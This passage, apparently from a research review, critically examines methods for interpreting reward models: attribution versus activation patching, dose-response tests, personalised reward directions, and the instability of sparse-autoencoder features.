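The opposite error is to find a real difference in the text and assume that the reward model uses it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences affected the scores given by three reward models. GPT-4o read pairs of responses and described behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. Another language model then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. Only 35–38% of the descriptions passed both tests, with the reward rising after the addition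 and falling after the removal. Some failures may be due to clumsy editing, and some passes to luck, since almost any edit moves the reward a little. But a plausible description of how two responses differ is not enough to explain their scores.

A feature can also predict human choices without the reward model using it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) points out that a reward model can lower its training loss by relying on features that merely correlate with the preference, so it may use a different feature that usually occurs with this one.

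*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) partly connects the data to the trained model. It uses autoencoder features to measure how chosen responses differ from rejected ones, then compares these differences with how a language model's outputs change after DPO. It also compares each group of examples with the rest of the dataset instead of with zero, because chosen responses may activate more features just because they are longer. This method tests whether the data predict a change in behaviour, but does not identify the internal direction that produced it.

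To link the refusal feature from LMArena to a reward model, one would first check whether the model's activation differences predict the feature's strength on held-out pairs. This would give a candidate direction in the model. The dot product of that direction with the reward head w_r would then show whether refusing should raise or lower the score, at least at the last layer.

The next step would require response pairs that differ in refusal and as little else as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives instructions for making such pairs for other traits. One instruction is to make a response vaguer, and another is to make the vague version more specific while keeping roughly the same length. If the reward changes with the edits, and removing the direction from the activations removes that effect, the reward model's direction probably corresponds to the text feature.

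The relabelling experiment is a further check because it produced reward models trained on the same responses but with different labels on the refusal pairs. If the models use a refusal direction, its dot product with w_r should be higher after the relabelling, and may change from negative to positive.

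## Do the directions cause the reward or only accompany it?

At the last layer, moving an activation along any direction changes the reward unless the direction is at right angles to the reward head. Experiments there need to test whether a property of the text, such as a confident tone, moves the activation along that direction. At earlier layers, it is also uncertain whether the direction affects the reward at all, because later layers can amplify it, cancel it or not use it. The main study of this question in reward models, Nadaf's work with *reward-lens*, found almost no agreement between what parts of the network seem to contribute to the reward and how the reward changes when those parts are replaced. Flaws in the experiment probably explain much of that disagreement.

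### Attribution, patching and dose-response

Each layer of a reward model has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Each of these components adds a vector to the residual stream. Attribution computes w_r · c, where c is the vector a component adds at the final token. Activation patching replaces c with c′, the same component's output on another response, then runs the rest of the network and records the change in reward. A dose-response test adds αv to an activation, where v is a direction, and measures the reward for several values of α.

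Let h be the activation just after the component, and let F(h) be everything the later layers add to it. Leaving aside the rescaling before the head, replacing c with c′ lowers the reward by

w_r · (c − c′) + w_r · [F(h) − F(h − c + c′)]

Attribution measures only the direct effect, the first term, while patching measures the sum. The next table shows how much the two measurements can differ when one removes a component (c′ = 0).

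| Component | Direct effect | Indirect effect through later layers | Total effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, used by a later layer | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Middle, with a backup | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Last | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The early component's output is orthogonal to w_r, so its attribution is zero, but a later layer turns that output into reward. Removing the middle component makes another one add 0.8 in its place. Nothing follows the last component, so attribution and patching must agree on its effect.

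Language models do compensate for ablated components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer increases the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of the compensation to the final MLP. For one attention head, 1,000 neurons in that MLP accounted for about half of the change. Contributions also cancel one another in an intact network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites Oskin's measurement of 18 models, in which the contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times those in its favour. A single large attribution may therefore have little to do with the final output.

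Attribution patching, the gradient estimate that Riggs used on the GPT-J reward model, includes indirect effects but treats the later layers as linear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that its main error is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. This error comes mostly from the layers after the patched component. Correcting for the component's own curvature made the estimates worse, but a correction based on the whole network reduced the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

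### The reward-lens experiments

Nadaf analysed Skywork and ArmoRM, which both have 32 layers, on about 695 RewardBench pairs each: 200 for helpfulness, 200 for safety, 200 for correctness and 95 for verbosity. The analysis uses each pair's label to identify the preferred response. For ArmoRM, Nadaf ignored the gate and used the plain average of the 19 weight vectors as w_r, so the projections measure a score that the model doesn't output.

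Skywork's projected gap between the two responses reaches half its final size late in the network, at 0.90 to 0.93 of the depth in every category. In ArmoRM it does so at 0.64 to 0.78 of the depth, and the point varies much more between pairs. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's multiple objectives, though the averaged head could also be responsible.

In both models, attribution placed the last MLP among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category reported. In Skywork, the MLPs just before it appeared almost as often. Skywork's ten largest contributors were also nearly the same in every category. The overlap between the lists (shared components divided by all components in either list) was 0.82 to 1.00, compared with 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. Attribution to whole components is therefore of little use for identifying which quality Skywork is responding to.

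For the patching experiment, Nadaf used the first pair in each of three categories. In the preferred response's run, Nadaf replaced the output of each of the 64 components, one at a time, with the same component's output from the other response's run. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
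|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but patching effects near zero. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention sublayer (6.09). According to Nadaf, parallel paths compensate when a late MLP is patched, but nothing downstream can make up for damage to an early layer.

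### How much the negative correlation shows

The correlations come from three pairs per model. The 64 components belong to the same network and process the same two texts, so the p-value of 0.0002 for helpfulness in Skywork applies to one pair and doesn't show that the pattern holds for others. Nadaf acknowledges this but considers the conclusion robust because it holds across six combinations of model and category. But two of the six correlations are positive, and for correctness in ArmoRM the Pearson correlation was +0.42. Patching one pair took about 30 minutes, so patching 30 would have taken 15 hours per model.

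Compensation by parallel paths cannot explain a near-zero effect from replacing the last MLP's output, because only the final rescaling and the head come after it. By default, the library reports a pair's attribution as the difference between the two responses' contributions, which is 5.60 for this MLP. Replacing its output at the final token should therefore change the projection by 5.60.

The likely cause is how the library lines up the two responses. It copies activations position by position, up to the end of the shorter text. If the preferred response is longer, its final token keeps its own activation. The head reads only that token, so patching the last MLP can't affect the reward, however much that MLP contributes. If the preferred response is shorter, its final token receives the activation of the token at the same position in the other response, which may be in the middle of a sentence.

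Early layers have the opposite problem. The first MLP works almost directly on the words, so replacing its output throughout a response gives the later layers a mixture of two texts. This lowered the reward by 30.31, nearly five times the average helpfulness gap in Skywork (6.4). If the patch had only made the preferred response look like the other one, the reward should have fallen by roughly the gap between them. This pair's gap may have been larger than average, but such a large fall suggests that the patch produced something worse than either response.

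The procedure therefore tends to shrink late effects and inflate early ones. Attribution is largest in late layers, so a negative correlation could appear even if attribution were accurate. Nadaf's advice to use attribution for exploration and confirm important claims by intervention is still sound, because direct and total effects differ. But the experiment doesn't show how much they differ in a reward model. A better experiment would use many pairs whose two members have the same number of tokens and differ in only a word or two.

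### Six concept directions

Nadaf also computed directions for six named concepts from final-layer activations, using a few labelled examples of each, and rescaled them to length 1. For the dose-response test, Nadaf then added between −2 and 2 units of each direction. The table gives the results for Skywork, with the slope divided by the cosine in the last column.

| Concept | Cosine with w_r | Reward per unit added (slope) | Ratio |
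|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The dose-response curves were almost perfectly straight, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents agreement, for example, as a linear direction. But at the last layer a straight line follows from the linear head:

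w_r · (h + αv) + b = r + α(w_r · v)

The slope is w_r · v, which equals the cosine times the length of w_r. The ratio of slope to cosine should therefore be the same for every concept, apart from small effects of the rescaling before the head. The ratios in the table are all within 5% of one another, which suggests that Nadaf added the directions at the last layer, the library's default. If so, the test only measures the cosine again. A random vector would also give a straight line. The arbitrary mixture "helpful and long" gives one in the toy reward model, where it adds 1.1 to the reward per unit.

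A dose-response test is more informative at an earlier layer, where the outcome depends on how the later layers process the change. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) ran such tests on language models and found directions that could be used to read a property but had no effect on the output at any strength tried.

Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both directions align positively with the reward. If the two directions differed only in tone, their cosines with w_r would have opposite signs. Suppose instead that the confidence direction is s + u and the hedging direction is s − u, where s is what they share and u is the difference in tone. Then

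w · s = (0.261 + 0.245)/2 = 0.253

w · u = (0.261 − 0.245)/2 = 0.008

where w is w_r rescaled to length 1. On this account, the shared part supplies 97% of the confidence direction's alignment with the reward. The remaining 0.008 is smaller than the typical cosine between w_r and a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, which is about 0.016.

The shared part could be anything that distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones, whatever the concept. For instance, the positive examples might be better written or more complete. If reward training stretches the final activations along w_r, as suggested earlier, even a small difference in overall quality could produce a sizeable alignment. A shared component would explain why all six cosines are positive and fairly similar. It would also fit Nadaf's finding that Skywork's directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had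 cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 with one another.

Nadaf also tested Skywork directly on text, comparing responses that were meant to have the same content but differ in style. Skywork scored confident versions below hedged ones and long versions below short ones, although the directions for confidence and verbosity both align with the reward. It also strongly penalised flattering agreement with a false claim, although agreement has the highest alignment of the six directions. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. A shared quality component would explain the alignment without that assumption. The tests used only two or three pairs per style, so the signs of these differences might not be the same in a larger sample.

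Using the same pairs for both concepts would remove the shared component from the comparison. If each answer had a confident and a hedged version, the two directions would be exact opposites. A control direction, made from pairs with the same difference in quality but no difference in tone, would then show how much of the alignment comes from quality.

### Interventions outside the normal range

An intervention can also change the reward through a mechanism that the model never uses on real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that several common interventions move activations outside their natural distribution. This shift doesn't matter for many claims if it has no effect on the later layers, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

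Their worked example uses a small network that adds up three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if the sum is positive. Ordinary members of class A activate the first or second unit, and members of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one member of B raises its sum to 0.5, so the network assigns it to A. But the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which no ordinary input activates. Nadaf and others also use the average difference to construct concept directions, so a successful dose-response test at an early layer could have the same flaw.

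Large doses make this more likely. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied one steering vector in each of two language models. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change in activation they were meant to imitate. They produced 54% and 82% of a reference effect at full length, but less than 2% at natural length. In one of the models, directions built for other purposes worked about as well as the intended one at the same length. Removing a direction can cause similar problems, because setting it to zero is also a dose that may fall outside the normal range (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*).

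The *reward-lens* library includes a check for this, though Nadaf reports no results from it. The check computes the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between coordinates. It flags distances above 2. For normally distributed activations with 4,096 coordinates, the typical distance is √4096 = 64, so this threshold would flag nearly every ordinary activation unless the library rescales the distance first. The library then classes a flagged patch as "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the pair's reward gap, but a component that causes the preference would also meet that condition.

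Distance may be the wrong thing to measure anyway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so they would know which interventions succeeded by the wrong route. They scored each detection method by how often it ranked a wrong-route success as more suspicious than a genuine one, where chance is 0.5. Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model and task. A method that measured how much of the decision depended on later neurons leaving their normal ranges did much better (0.82 to 1.00), except when the hidden pathway kept every neuron within its range.

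In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring, but the test caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that stayed within range. Liu and Chen also used gradient descent to search for a direction that changed the model's choice of pronoun. When the planted pathway drove neurons out of range, 81–100% of the search's successes relied mainly on that pathway. A direction optimised to change the reward therefore needs more scrutiny than one found by PCA or averaging.

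### Evidence that would justify calling a direction a cause

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that two things occur together from evidence that changing one changes the other. It stresses that even a successful intervention doesn't show that the researcher has found the only mechanism. A dose-response test at the last layer also can't single out one direction because, as explained earlier, infinitely many directions have the same effect there.

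A more convincing test would start from the text. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changes the final answer of a mathematics solution from correct to wrong, or the reverse, and checks that the reward moves as expected. This can show that the reward depends on the answer, but it doesn't locate a direction. To do that, one could run the edited text while holding the activation's position along v at its value for the original text:

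h_held = h_edited − [(h_edited − h_original) · v] v

If the edit lowers the reward by 1.0, but by only 0.3 when the position along v is held fixed, then 70% of the effect depends on movement along v at that layer. Both positions along v come from real texts, so this intervention is less likely than a large dose to push the activation out of its normal range.

The test needs two controls. Holding a random direction fixed should leave the effect almost intact, and holding v fixed should not block the effects of unrelated edits, such as a change of tone. The second control is essential because, at the last layer, holding w_r fixed would block the effect of every edit. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) similarly requires a positive result to pass a control for specificity. It treats a negative result only as "not established", since an intervention at another layer or strength might have worked.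 The ablations in the GPT-J reward model came closest to this standard because they included such controls.

Correctly predicting how a direction's effect depends on context would be stronger evidence. Shih and colleagues trained a language model to track a system through a series of moves, then changed the model's internal record of the current state. The model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Researchers could test a direction for agreement in a similar way. In a reward model that gives accurate responses higher rewards, adding the direction at an early layer should raise the reward when the user is right and lower it when the user is wrong. A direction for general quality should raise it in both cases.

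## Are planted directions recovered, and do individual values appear in real data?

Reward Basis Decomposition, a method from Eldagla and colleagues that fits a common set of directions to many users, recovers planted directions well enough to predict the choices of invented users. On two real datasets, however, directions fitted to individual people predict their choices no better than one direction shared by everyone. Another method, which looks at one specific feature, does find individual differences in one of these datasets, so the null result doesn't show that people all want the same things.

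### Why plant the answer?

Nobody knows the true directions in real preference data, so when a method finds none, it may have failed or there may be none to find. Researchers can tell these cases apart by simulating users with known reward directions, generating choices from those directions, and checking whether the method recovers them.

Recovering planted directions shows only that a method works when the data match its assumptions. Simulated users usually have rewards that are exactly linear in the activations and never change with context, and they make no mistakes when choosing. Real people may differ in all three ways. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) simulated users whose rewards were weighted averages of the scores from ten existing reward models, which is the form its method assumes. The method predicted 93.8% of the choices of the most diverse users, compared with 86.4%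 for one pooled reward model.

### How the two methods work

LoRe (low-rank reward modeling) assumes, as many recommender systems do, that everyone's taste is a mixture of a few common patterns. The reward for user u is

r_u = eᵀVw_u

As before, e is the activation and V contains the candidate directions. All users share V's K columns, but each has their own weights w_u. Training keeps the network frozen and fits V and the weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss on each user's pairs. For a new user, V stays fixed and only the K weights are fitted, which must be non-negative and add up to one.

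Reward Basis Decomposition drops that restriction and splits the weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the user's deviation from it. If V has a single column, for length, one user can have a weight of 0.5 and another −0.5, whereas LoRe would need separate columns for "long" and "short".

The training loss also includes two penalties,

λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ (1/N) Σ ‖Vδ_u‖²

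where N is the number of users. Without them, one could add any vector to w̄ and subtract it from every δ_u without changing a single reward, so the penalties determine the split. Tuning selected 0.01 for λ_pop and 10 for λ_δ. At those values, about 99.9% of any preference that all users share ends up in the population term.

The columns of V are still arbitrary, for the reason given earlier, but changing the basis doesn't alter the population direction Vw̄ or a user's direction V(w̄ + δ_u). Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only these two kinds of direction. The method needs preference labels and a record of which user gave each one, but no attribute labels.

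### Sixty invented users

Eldagla and colleagues built 60 personas from 10 concepts. Each persona liked a few concepts and disliked a few others. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, one for the high end and one for the low end of every concept. The researchers calculated which responses each persona would choose.

All the personas judged the same responses. If each had judged texts written for it, a single direction could have predicted the choices by detecting which texts were tailored to a persona. The test also used prompts that had not appeared in training.

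| Direction used to predict a persona's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base reward model's head | 0.480 |
| One fitted direction for everyone | 0.522 |
| The persona's own fitted direction | 0.911 |
| The persona's true direction | 1.000 |

Averaged over four runs, a persona's own fitted direction scored 0.40 higher than another persona's. The method clearly succeeded at prediction, but the test was easier than its ten concepts suggest. With only one column in V, where a persona can only like or dislike a single shared direction, the method already scored 0.890. LoRe scored 0.509 with one column and 0.888 with two, as expected if it needs a second column for the opposite sign. Most of the disagreement among the 60 personas therefore seems to lie along one axis.

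Recovering the directions themselves was harder. Only about half of the personas had a fitted direction that was closer to their own planted direction than to anyone else's. LoRe's rate was 16 percentage points lower on average. So a direction can predict a person's choices well but describe their values poorly.

### A signal planted in real pairs

The second test used real response pairs from PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues chose a direction and replaced each difference vector's component along it with a signal of known size. The signal favoured the direction for one group of users and its opposite for the other.

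Accuracy was 0.54 with no signal. It rose to 0.83 with a signal half as long as the median difference vector, even with only 15 pairs per user. Users' own directions scored 0.88, while a single global direction scored 0.57. The results were almost the same whether the planted direction was random or represented confidence or fluency.

This result rules out the simplest explanation for a null result on PRISM, that 15 pairs are never enough. But the planted signal was too strong to show whether the method would detect a preference of realistic size. In 4,096 dimensions, a difference vector typically has only 1/64 of its length along a random direction, so the signal was about 32 times the natural variation along that direction. The only other strength reported was eight times larger.

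### Real users

Community Alignment offers the better chance of finding individual directions. The sample contained 200 users, with a median of 225 pairs each. The base reward model had an accuracy of 0.640. Reward Basis Decomposition improved on this by 0.030, but the per-user terms contributed −0.0007 ± 0.0019 to the gain. Removing the penalty on these terms did not help, nor did restricting the analysis to the 37 users with at least 250 pairs.

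When every deviation is zero, the model is an ordinary reward head refitted to the pooled pairs. The 0.030 improvement therefore comes from adapting the head to a new dataset and doesn't depend on knowing who made each choice.

Eldagla and colleagues also fitted the model to 140 users, froze V and w̄, and learned only a deviation for each of the remaining 60.

| Pairs from the new user | Shared direction | After adaptation | Change |
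|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.666 | 0.654 | −0.012 ± 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.655 | −0.011 ± 0.010 |
| 25 | 0.666 | 0.663 | −0.003 ± 0.004 |
| 50 | 0.666 | 0.661 | −0.005 ± 0.003 |

Adaptation never helped, whereas five examples made a large difference for the PCA heads. Those examples all concerned one named quality, while pairs from a real user mix many qualities.

On PRISM, the shared direction scored 0.633 and the base model 0.590. Again, a user's own direction did no better than someone else's. PRISM is weaker evidence because its 1,029 users had a median of only about 15 pairs.

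These results conflict with those of Bose and colleagues, who reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM for LoRe and 62.5% for a pooled model, using fewer than four examples per user. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists. The rejected responses therefore reached the network with extra brackets and quotation marks, which a model could use to identify the chosen response. Correcting this error lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the base model.

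LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that the fault had affected their published numbers. The fault may not fully explain them, since Eldagla and colleagues got 0.98 rather than 0.71 with the faulty code. Bose and colleagues also reported a gain on summaries of Reddit posts (66.5% against 63.7%), which Eldagla and colleagues did not try to reproduce.

### Why the individual directions might be missing

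People probably differ more than a literal reading of the null result suggests. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people within each country disagreed widely about which values a response should express. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that disagreement between annotators reflects real differences in what people want, and that pooled training treats these differences as noise.

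The null result appears in both PRISM and Community Alignment. The lack of variety in PRISM's responses may explain it there, but Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment to fix this problem.

People's choices are also noisy. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had them talk to four models, then rate and rank them. The ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. Yet 92% agreed that their original description of how an AI should behave still fitted them, so their stated preferences were fairly stable.

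Another possibility is that the model is too simple. A fixed set of weights can't represent someone who wants a quick answer at work and a long one at home. Gârbacea stresses this dependence on context, and *P-GenRM* (2026) introduces a reward model that infers a new description of the user for each situation. The frozen activations are also a limitation. They come from Skywork, which was trained to produce one score for everyone, so they may contain little information about qualities people disagree on.

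The best evidence for a real but small effect comes from Movva and colleagues, who also used Community Alignment. They fitted a common model to the less active annotators. For each more active annotator, they then used up to 16 conversations to adjust only the weight on one feature, paragraphs instead of lists. This raised the AUC on held-out conversations by up to 1.1 percentage points. They chose this feature because annotators disagreed about it far more than about any other.

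Reward Basis Decomposition can't easily make the same adjustment. With one column, every user's direction is a multiple of the shared one, so users can't differ on formatting alone. Using eight columns means fitting eight weights per user, and nothing in the method singles out formatting. Searching for any kind of difference may add too much noise to detect one of this size.

Studies of other personalised models also find small gains on PRISM. Kirk and colleagues trained one language model on pooled PRISM preferences and another that also adapted to each user, representing users as mixtures of shared components, much as LoRe does. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.33 points above an untuned one, and the adapted model only another 1.46 points higher. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues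 (2025) found that a pooled 8-billion-parameter reward model predicted 64.3% of PRISM choices, while three personalised methods predicted 54–58%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the pooled model had more training data, but adding written descriptions of users to that model didn't reliably help either.

There may be more to gain on preferences specific to each user. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests these, ordinary reward models score well below a near-perfect oracle.

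These results suggest that individual differences exist in the real data but are concentrated in a few features, and that they add little to prediction once a model has learned what people share.

### What the shared direction contains

Since the shared direction accounts for all of the improvement, Eldagla and colleagues tried to interpret it by comparing it with 11 concept directions, computed from contrasting texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. They used 10,000 random directions to decide which alignments were larger than expected by chance.

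Seven concepts passed: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity, formatting, repetition (negatively) and factuality. The first five still passed after the researchers removed the part of the shared direction that lay along the original reward head. A fitted direction might align with concepts merely because both lie where activations vary most. To check for this, the researchers assigned the preference labels by coin toss and refitted the direction, and no concept passed.

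The alignments are real but tiny. The largest cosine, for confidence, is 0.077, which accounts for 0.6% of the direction's squared length. By comparison, the original head's cosines with most of the concepts are between 0.36 and 0.49 in absolute value. The 11 concepts also overlap. The directions for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98, and the whole library contains about 3.5 independent directions by one measure. This fits the earlier suspicion that many concept directions share a component for general quality.

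The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and listed the 50 features most aligned with each direction. The lists for the shared direction and the original head had one feature in common on PRISM and two on Community Alignment. The cosine between the shared direction and the head was also close to zero (0.012 and 0.055). Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the shared direction is a distinct axis and that its advantage doesn't come from the head.

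On Community Alignment, the paper's own numbers contradict the second part of this claim. Removing the head's component lowered accuracy from 0.705 to 0.663. The head alone scored 0.636, so the removal eliminated about 60% of the advantage over the head, even though the component made up only 0.3% of the direction's squared length. On PRISM, removing it made almost no difference.

Cosines are a poor guide to how similarly two directions score responses, because they ignore how much activations vary along each direction. The scores from the shared direction and the head correlate at 0.63 on PRISM and 0.75 on Community Alignment, although the vectors are nearly at right angles. Fitting a reward head with a light penalty gives directions with little variance a large weight, as the earlier formula shows. This can change the vector's direction a lot while changing the scores much less.

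Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a direction to each. The directions had a cosine of 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92, and each predicted the other half's choices about equally well. The data determine the reward model's behavior much better than they determine the vector, so a list of the concepts or features nearest to that vector could change with the sample.

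### Concept directions depend on who wrote the texts

The concept directions have a separate problem. For six concepts, Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models the same instructions and compared the resulting directions. They also split each model's texts in half to see how much a direction varied by chance.

| Concept | Cosine between halves, first model | Cosine between halves, second model | Cosine between the two models' directions |
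|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Repetition | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| **Mean** | **0.95** | **0.96** | **0.67** |

Each model's texts gave nearly the same direction from either half, so the disagreement between models isn't sampling noise. The disagreement is worst for repetition, where the models' directions are partly opposite even though both sets of texts looked correct to the researchers. The texts must also differ in something other than repetition, perhaps in how well each model wrote the non-repetitive versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 generated the study's two concept libraries. If these were also the two models compared here, the disagreement occurs even between models from the same developer.

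With the second model's texts, the concepts stayed in the same order, but diversity's alignment fell below the chance threshold. This can happen because two directions for the same concept may differ substantially. If their cosine is 0.667, the second is 0.667 times the first plus a perpendicular remainder of length √(1 − 0.667²) ≈ 0.75. An alignment of 0.05 with the first direction can then disappear or change sign with the second if the reward direction has even a small component along that remainder.

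Eldagla and colleagues recommend either reporting which model wrote the texts or averaging over several models. Averaging should reduce the quirks of any one model, but it would not remove confounds that all the models share, such as writing the confident answers better than the hesitant ones.

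## Do the directions match concepts that people care about?

Some directions match recognisable concepts well, but a convincing name is not enough to show that a direction does. Someone who reports that a reward model has an "honesty direction" that people care about is usually making four claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The direction is stable | It reappears when researchers change the random seed, the dictionary size or the sample of data |
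| Its description is accurate | The description predicts the direction's readings on new texts, including near misses |
| It tracks the concept and not a correlate | Its reading follows the concept when researchers vary the two separately |
| People endorse the concept | People who understand the concept agree that it should affect the score |

A direction can pass one test and fail the others. For example, PCA's components are reproducible but may mean nothing. A length direction could be stable and accurately described, but few people want responses to score higher just because they are longer.

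### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. They then paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

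Later studies use the same threshold with slightly different matching rules. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) varied how many features could be active at once. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a dictionary of only 15 features.

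| Study | Language model | Dictionary size | Features that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 52% (in at least 95% of the other runs) |
| Lim and colleagues, 64 active | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64% (in all three runs) |
| Lim and colleagues, 256 active | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 3% (in all three runs) |
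| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, but smaller dictionaries with fewer active features are fairly clearly more stable. The 3% result is an extreme case, because nearly four fifths of the features in that dictionary were almost never active.

Unstable features can still have good descriptions. Paulo and Belrose found one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when the feature was active, yet the dictionary from the other run had no similar feature. A single run therefore misses some meaningful features.

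Gerasimov and colleagues offer a good explanation for at least part of the instability. The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space in every run. The autoencoders seem to have found the same region but divided it along different axes, which is the rotation problem again. To test this, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

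They also found that unstable features matter less to a language model. Masking unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than masking a quarter as many stable ones. This is only partly reassuring for reward models, because a feature could matter little for predicting text and still affect the score. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones, and fragments such as "https" were among the features that changed the GPT-J model's reward.

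Training dozens of autoencoders takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues found that six statistics from a single run predict which features will reappear in other runs, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Crowded features were more likely to reappear than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. Reconstruction was nearly as good as before.

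These experiments all used language models. The closest 2026 result for a reward model concerns the single shared direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to many users' choices. Its cosine similarity was 0.9999 across seeds and 0.86 across different splits of the data. The agreement across seeds shows that the optimiser is reliable, but not that the data determine the direction, because fitting one penalised direction to fixed activations has essentially one best answer. The figure for different splits probably overstates the agreement, because random splits share many of their training pairs. For the two separate halves of users mentioned earlier, the cosine was only 0.37.

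### Different sizes, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would converge on a complete list of basic concepts. They moved features between autoencoders of different sizes. If adding a feature from the larger dictionary improved the smaller one's reconstruction, the smaller one had been missing something. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary.

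Larger dictionaries also contained features that combined several features of smaller ones. To break these down into parts, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the first autoencoder's dictionary vectors. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors. But when GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

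Sparsity encourages such combinations. Suppose a response in the toy reward model is 1.6 units more helpful and 1.2 units longer than the typical one. A small dictionary needs two features to represent this response, but a larger one may have a single feature for "helpful and long", with direction (0.8, 0.6).

| Dictionary | Active features | Sum of strengths | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
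| Small | Helpful (1.6), long (1.2) | 2.8 | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| Large | Helpful and long (2.0) | 2.0 | 2.2 |

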